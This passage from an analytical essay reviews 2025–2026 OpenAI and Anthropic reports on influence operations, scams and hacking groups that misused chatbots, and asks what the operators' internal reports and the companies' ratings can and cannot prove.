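The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had generated the posts or memes. But the refusal did not stop the campaign, and it does not appear to have delayed it by more than a couple of weeks. The user had already worked out the six elements and needed help only to refine them.

Axios reported that the campaign had probably gone ahead using locally hosted Chinese models, and CyberScoop also thought the group had likely prepared it with a different model. The user's remarks about DeepSeek and Qwen make this a reasonable guess, but there is little direct evidence. The artist labelled four of the five cartoons on one Pixiv account as AI-generated, which shows that somebody used an image model. Nobody has shown that another model replaced ChatGPT as the planner, and a few experienced officers could have finished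 a plan like this without one.

If operators did use an open-weights model, no company could have banned them from it, because a developer can't take back a downloaded copy. Operators can also use several models even if no request has been refused, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding operators who used several. Refusing a request is therefore most useful against people who have no good substitute, unlike a police department with its own machines, which has several.

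The refusal happened to help the investigators because it left the account open, and the user came back with the status report that contained the hashtag. If OpenAI had banned the user on the day of the first request, it would have known about the plan but probably never learned that anyone carried it out. The company does not claim to have waited on purpose, and waiting would be hard to defend as a general policy because the people named in such a plan may suffer while investigators watch.

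When OpenAI banned the account, the operation lost a tool for editing its reports, but the teams kept their staff, their fake accounts and any models on their own machines. OpenAI also lost its view of the monthly reports. According to the user, the platforms did more immediate damage when they removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days. OpenAI's main contribution was the information it could publish, including a hashtag and a list of tactics that platforms and dissidents could look out for. Targets who know that an operator may be provoking them so they can report the replies can at least decide not to answer.

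### Quotas, managers and price lists

The same report covered four smaller sets of internal documents, from a Cambodian romance scam and three influence operations. OpenAI named the scam "Date Bait". It advertised a fake dating service called "Klub Romantis" to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist sent them to Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code. Staff on Telegram persuaded them to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions" before attempting the final "kill".

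When the staff thought a victim had paid as much as possible, they blocked the victim and marked the case as closed. The "kill" values in the scam's daily reports were targets, so their total is the amount the scammers hoped to steal, not the amount they actually stole. One letter that a scammer pasted into ChatGPT demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI's caption converts this to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of the time it was closer to $1,200.

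"Trolling Stone" was a campaign about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. Users in several countries, including someone in Pakistan connected to a for-hire business, generated articles and comments that defended Rudnev or attacked the Argentine courts. They also left complaints under posts about music by the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone, because the magazine had published an unflattering article about Rudnev. The user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help carrying out instructions that someone had sent, which required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates from the user. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate another set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. These instructions included further quotas and advice on making the accounts look real.

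Public data also suggested a dispersed workforce, since Facebook listed people in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan as managers of the campaign's supposedly Argentine news pages. A worker can meet a quota of 20 posts a day even if nobody reads them, and the typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still rated the operation a low Category 4 on the Breakout Scale, because regional news sites in Argentina had published some of its articles.

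In "No Bell", a single user, probably in Russia, wrote articles and posts about African politics. The user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions and attributed them to a manager. These included edits and detailed comments on individual articles, so somebody more senior was reading the drafts closely. The user also explained that one article, which proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team, which readers could not have learned from the article itself. The operation had little success on Facebook, but it placed articles by the invented Bergen scholar in African newspapers, and OpenAI rated it at the low end of Category 4.

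The most expensive plans came from "Fish Food", a group of accounts connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including running social media accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media, and using a network of accounts to amplify them. The same user asked it to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. Other prompts were about a campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo and options for Madagascar, including inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

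OpenAI could confirm part of what Rybar was offering. It found X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar posting comments that the user had generated in batches, roughly as a network of amplifiers would. It found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals and no evidence that a client had paid for them.

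## June to October 2026: reports to superiors and the problem of inflated claims

On 10 June 2026, OpenAI published its findings on the campaign against American data centres, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators, probably a team at a private Chinese technology company, used ChatGPT to write work reports, which were mostly about their methods. In October, OpenAI described Russian operators who used ChatGPT mainly to tell a superior how well they were doing, and some of what they wrote was untrue.

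### Plans for Facebook, posts on X

The Chinese team wanted credible, long-lasting accounts and content that would attract viewers in the target regions. One work report, which dealt only with Facebook, assessed how the site's groups, pages, hashtags, advertising tools, recommendation system and complaint procedures could each help the team reach more people. It also proposed testing topics and formats on different audiences. The report included advice on avoiding detection, but the rest resembled a small marketing agency's plan.

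However, the data-centre posts that OpenAI reproduced were all on X, and OpenAI gave no example of a Facebook account that followed the plan. The team may not have started work on Facebook, or it may have run its accounts there without ChatGPT. The report is good evidence of the team's plans for Facebook but very little evidence that it carried them out.

The operators posted comments and comic strips on X about rising prices in a grid operator's capacity auctions, through which it pays power stations in advance to be available. They took the facts from a legitimate regional newspaper and linked to real news stories. Hardly anyone responded, and OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts.

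The team's second audience was Chinese people living abroad. Its members asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, the dissident the police-linked user had also described targeting, and ChatGPT refused. They also posed as Chinese students, mothers and clerks in the United States and drafted messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer who lives there, to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. If it had worked, a real person would have voiced the criticism, and investigators counting likes on the team's own posts would have missed the effect.

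The same report covered a second group of accounts, "Tech and Tariffs". These users also had ChatGPT edit work reports, but OpenAI published nothing from those reports and drew its conclusions from the users' other requests. They asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners, school bullying and crowd movements in Shanghai, which suggested a link to China's public security system. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI could not establish who employed the users.

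### OpenAI's stake in the June cases

OpenAI is not neutral here, because it depends on data centres and benefits if Americans associate complaints about them with Beijing. The June report also connected the second group to the X accounts that spread false stories about stolen ChatGPT data. OpenAI's wording reflects its interests, as when it calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership".

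SlashGear's headline, *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, attributes to OpenAI a claim it did not make, which shows how easily readers can misread such a report. OpenAI wrote that the campaign did not appear to have shifted public opinion and that the operators had exploited concerns people already held. SlashGear's article itself noted that data centres already had a bad reputation. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was publishing the findings to help companies, governments and the public recognise covert attempts to manipulate legitimate debates.

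That answers the charge that OpenAI blamed China for a domestic argument, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI devoted a whole report to two campaigns with almost no audience. It probably wouldn't have done the same for a campaign against an unrelated industry. In its defence, OpenAI cited earlier research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant, which had found Chinese networks attacking Western rare-earth mining companies in 2022. Neither organisation was defending its own reputation, and their work makes a campaign against an American AI company more plausible.

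The conflict of interest matters most for the accounts that complained about stolen data. None of them appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to connect them to "Tech and Tariffs" through their behaviour. Some had reposted a tweet that a "Tech and Tariffs" user had generated. Accounts from both groups also once quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours. X seems to have suspended the accounts independently, which supports OpenAI's view that they were fake but doesn't show who ran them. OpenAI called the connection likely, which seems about right.

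### Anthropic's September cases

Anthropic, too, chooses which cases to publish. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to fake dating apps. According to the Florida radio station WDBO, nine of the cases were influence operations. Anthropic argued that social media companies can detect such an operation once its posts are circulating, but "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built".

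A provider that sees an operation early may never see how it turns out. Anthropic's report also covers government surveillance, and in one case, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models. Plans drafted with Claude would show what such a client wanted, but not how the finished system performed.

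Some of the hackers in Anthropic's report kept written records for their AI agents as well as for people. One group, probably based in Changsha, China, and including two undergraduates, saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that its agents could resume work in the next session. Thirteen more agents collected material from websites, including public American military and government sites. Other software turned it into digests in the style of intelligence reports and delivered them to a portal, presumably for somebody to read. A Russian-speaking extortionist kept a file on each target, had agents look for ways in, and added a finding to the running report only after a second test showed that the access worked.

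Records like these are probably more accurate than status reports, because a hacker who gives an agent a false password loses time when the agent fails. An employee who tells a manager that a campaign is going well may never have that claim tested.

Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so nobody can use them to estimate how many operators write their paperwork with Claude. Routine uses, such as tidying up a monthly summary, are unlikely to appear in a report of this kind. Anthropic also says that none of the cases involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class, except one in which someone illicitly used a model's outputs to train another. That may well be true, but Anthropic sells those models and has a commercial interest in saying so.

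### "Dark Clark"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation and gives each a section headed "Internal reporting". The operators of the Russian one, "Dark Clark", used ChatGPT mainly for such reporting. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they were writing to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. According to Huo's NPR report, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators' updates gave information about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia.

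The operators wrote mainly in Russian and worked on Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries. Most of their work seemed designed to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and some of it to influence domestic politics. Antoniuk (2026) explained in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also had ChatGPT produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings intended for the public. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

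The operators also appeared to control a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Using the invented name Mia Clark, they hired local researchers, paid their salaries and told them what to work on. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

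Other front organisations have been much cheaper. In August, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that used the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* found that much of the academic work on the institute's website appeared to be copied and misattributed. The institute also listed at least three current or former council experts as affiliates, none of whom had heard of it.

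A manager in Russia could have received an accurate report on the Social Research Center, with real staff and a growing list of publications, and still not known whether the center's work had helped Russia. Its studies of Indian migrants, for example, don't obviously harm Ukraine. The operators may have been building a reputation to use later, but that is a guess.

### The Peruvian schools

The operators told their superior that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to pose as the regional education authority in Lima, Peru, and instruct schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose followers killed many Polish civilians during the Second World War. The operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs. They claimed that they then placed stories in the Peruvian and Polish press accusing Ukraine of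 spreading extremism in Latin America.

Lautman distinguished between what the operators reported and what OpenAI confirmed. OpenAI found matching stories in both countries' media, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The evidence that schools held the events is weaker because it comes from the operators' reports. The press stories can't confirm it on their own, since the operators said they had arranged those stories. A reporter in Lima might be able to find out by calling the schools.

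### Taking credit for other people's work

OpenAI also found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. It warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", as Bot Mutiny reported.

False claims of credit also make it harder to identify the operators. They claimed to be behind a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and behind graffiti against Milei in Buenos Aires. Others had already linked both to Politology, also known as La Compañía, a successor to the propaganda network of the late Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. The claims might be true if the operators belonged to Politology, but if they belonged to another organisation, they were taking credit for a competitor's work.

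They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and about Wagner, Prigozhin's mercenary company, as either an employee or a rival might. Lautman described separate evidence that Politology used chatbots. In July, the research group All Eyes on Wagner had found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions connected to Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. Nobody has connected those subscriptions to Dark Clark, and OpenAI could not determine whether Dark Clark and Politology were the same organisation.

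### Why operators exaggerate to superiors

Covert operators can lie to their superiors more easily than most employees because their work doesn't carry their names. A manager in Russia, for example, has little way of knowing who painted graffiti on a wall in Buenos Aires. Even an honest operator would struggle to show that a false story changed anyone's opinion, and the operator's salary may depend on showing it. Managers may have little reason to question an operator's claims, because they probably have to report to someone too.

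Superiors can still ask for proof, which may be why the operators mentioned photographs from the schools and articles in the press. Such an operator can use a newspaper story to influence its readers and also attach it to the next report as evidence.

Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, show the same incentives without a chatbot. Several European news organisations obtained the files in 2024. The company worked on "Doppelganger", a campaign that imitated the websites of Western newspapers. Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies disinformation, argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs that the company had exaggerated its impact to the officials paying for it. He also thought anxious Western coverage had given the campaign its biggest boost.

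The comparison suggests that the Dark Clark reports are often useful on staff, tasks and targets, because operators have to know their own working methods. The reports are much less reliable on results, where operators have the most to gain from exaggerating and their superiors can check the least. Rid's argument is also awkward for OpenAI, because an operator could cite a threat report as evidence of success, and someone in Russia has probably already cited OpenAI's rating of Dark Clark in a report to a superior.

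### How the Category 5 rating can stand

OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The rating only requires that a prominent person amplified the operation in public, so it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's warning about the operators' claims. Anyone can check the European politician's reaction in the press, whether or not the other claims in the operators' reports are true. Investigators could use the reports to decide what to search for, and they did not have to count claims that matched nothing in public.

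These operators took credit for real events that they had not caused, so a matching newspaper story doesn't prove that they were responsible for it. OpenAI also needs evidence of their earlier work, such as a draft of the fake email that predates the stories. It was evidently satisfied in this case, because it called the episode a "Russian fake" without qualification. Fake documents and audio scripts are easier to trace, because OpenAI can see a user generate the text and then search for it online.

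OpenAI has had to lower a rating before, for "Stop News". The evidence for Dark Clark looks stronger because it includes public reactions from people outside the operation, but OpenAI could still have to lower that rating too.

If headteachers held events on the orders of a fake official, as the operators claimed, the operation would arguably belong in Category 6, which includes operations that lead to concrete action. But the evidence for the events came from the operators, and OpenAI rated the operation Category 5.

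The scale also records only the furthest point an operation reached, so one politician's comment can raise a campaign's score to five even if its other efforts failed.

### "Bogus Bylines"

The Iranian operators in the October report produced results that a client could easily check. They used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors in the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) noted that the network posted more after the US-Iran war began in 2026.

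The operators also had ChatGPT draft internal reports, according to Antoniuk. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, though it could not identify the firm. Such a firm would need reports to show what a client's money had bought, and a list of published articles with links would be hard to fake. The firm could still have exaggerated how much the articles mattered. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't measure how many read a given article.

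Where an article appeared also matters. Bot Mutiny reported that NPR had found a post by one of the invented journalists in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff do not review such posts before publication. A client who saw only the site's name might have thought an editor had accepted the piece.

The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. It said that among the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media outlets also tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

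That is plausible, but the result is partly built into the scale, which defines an operation that mainstream media amplify as Category 4. The 30 cases are also only those that OpenAI found and chose to publish.
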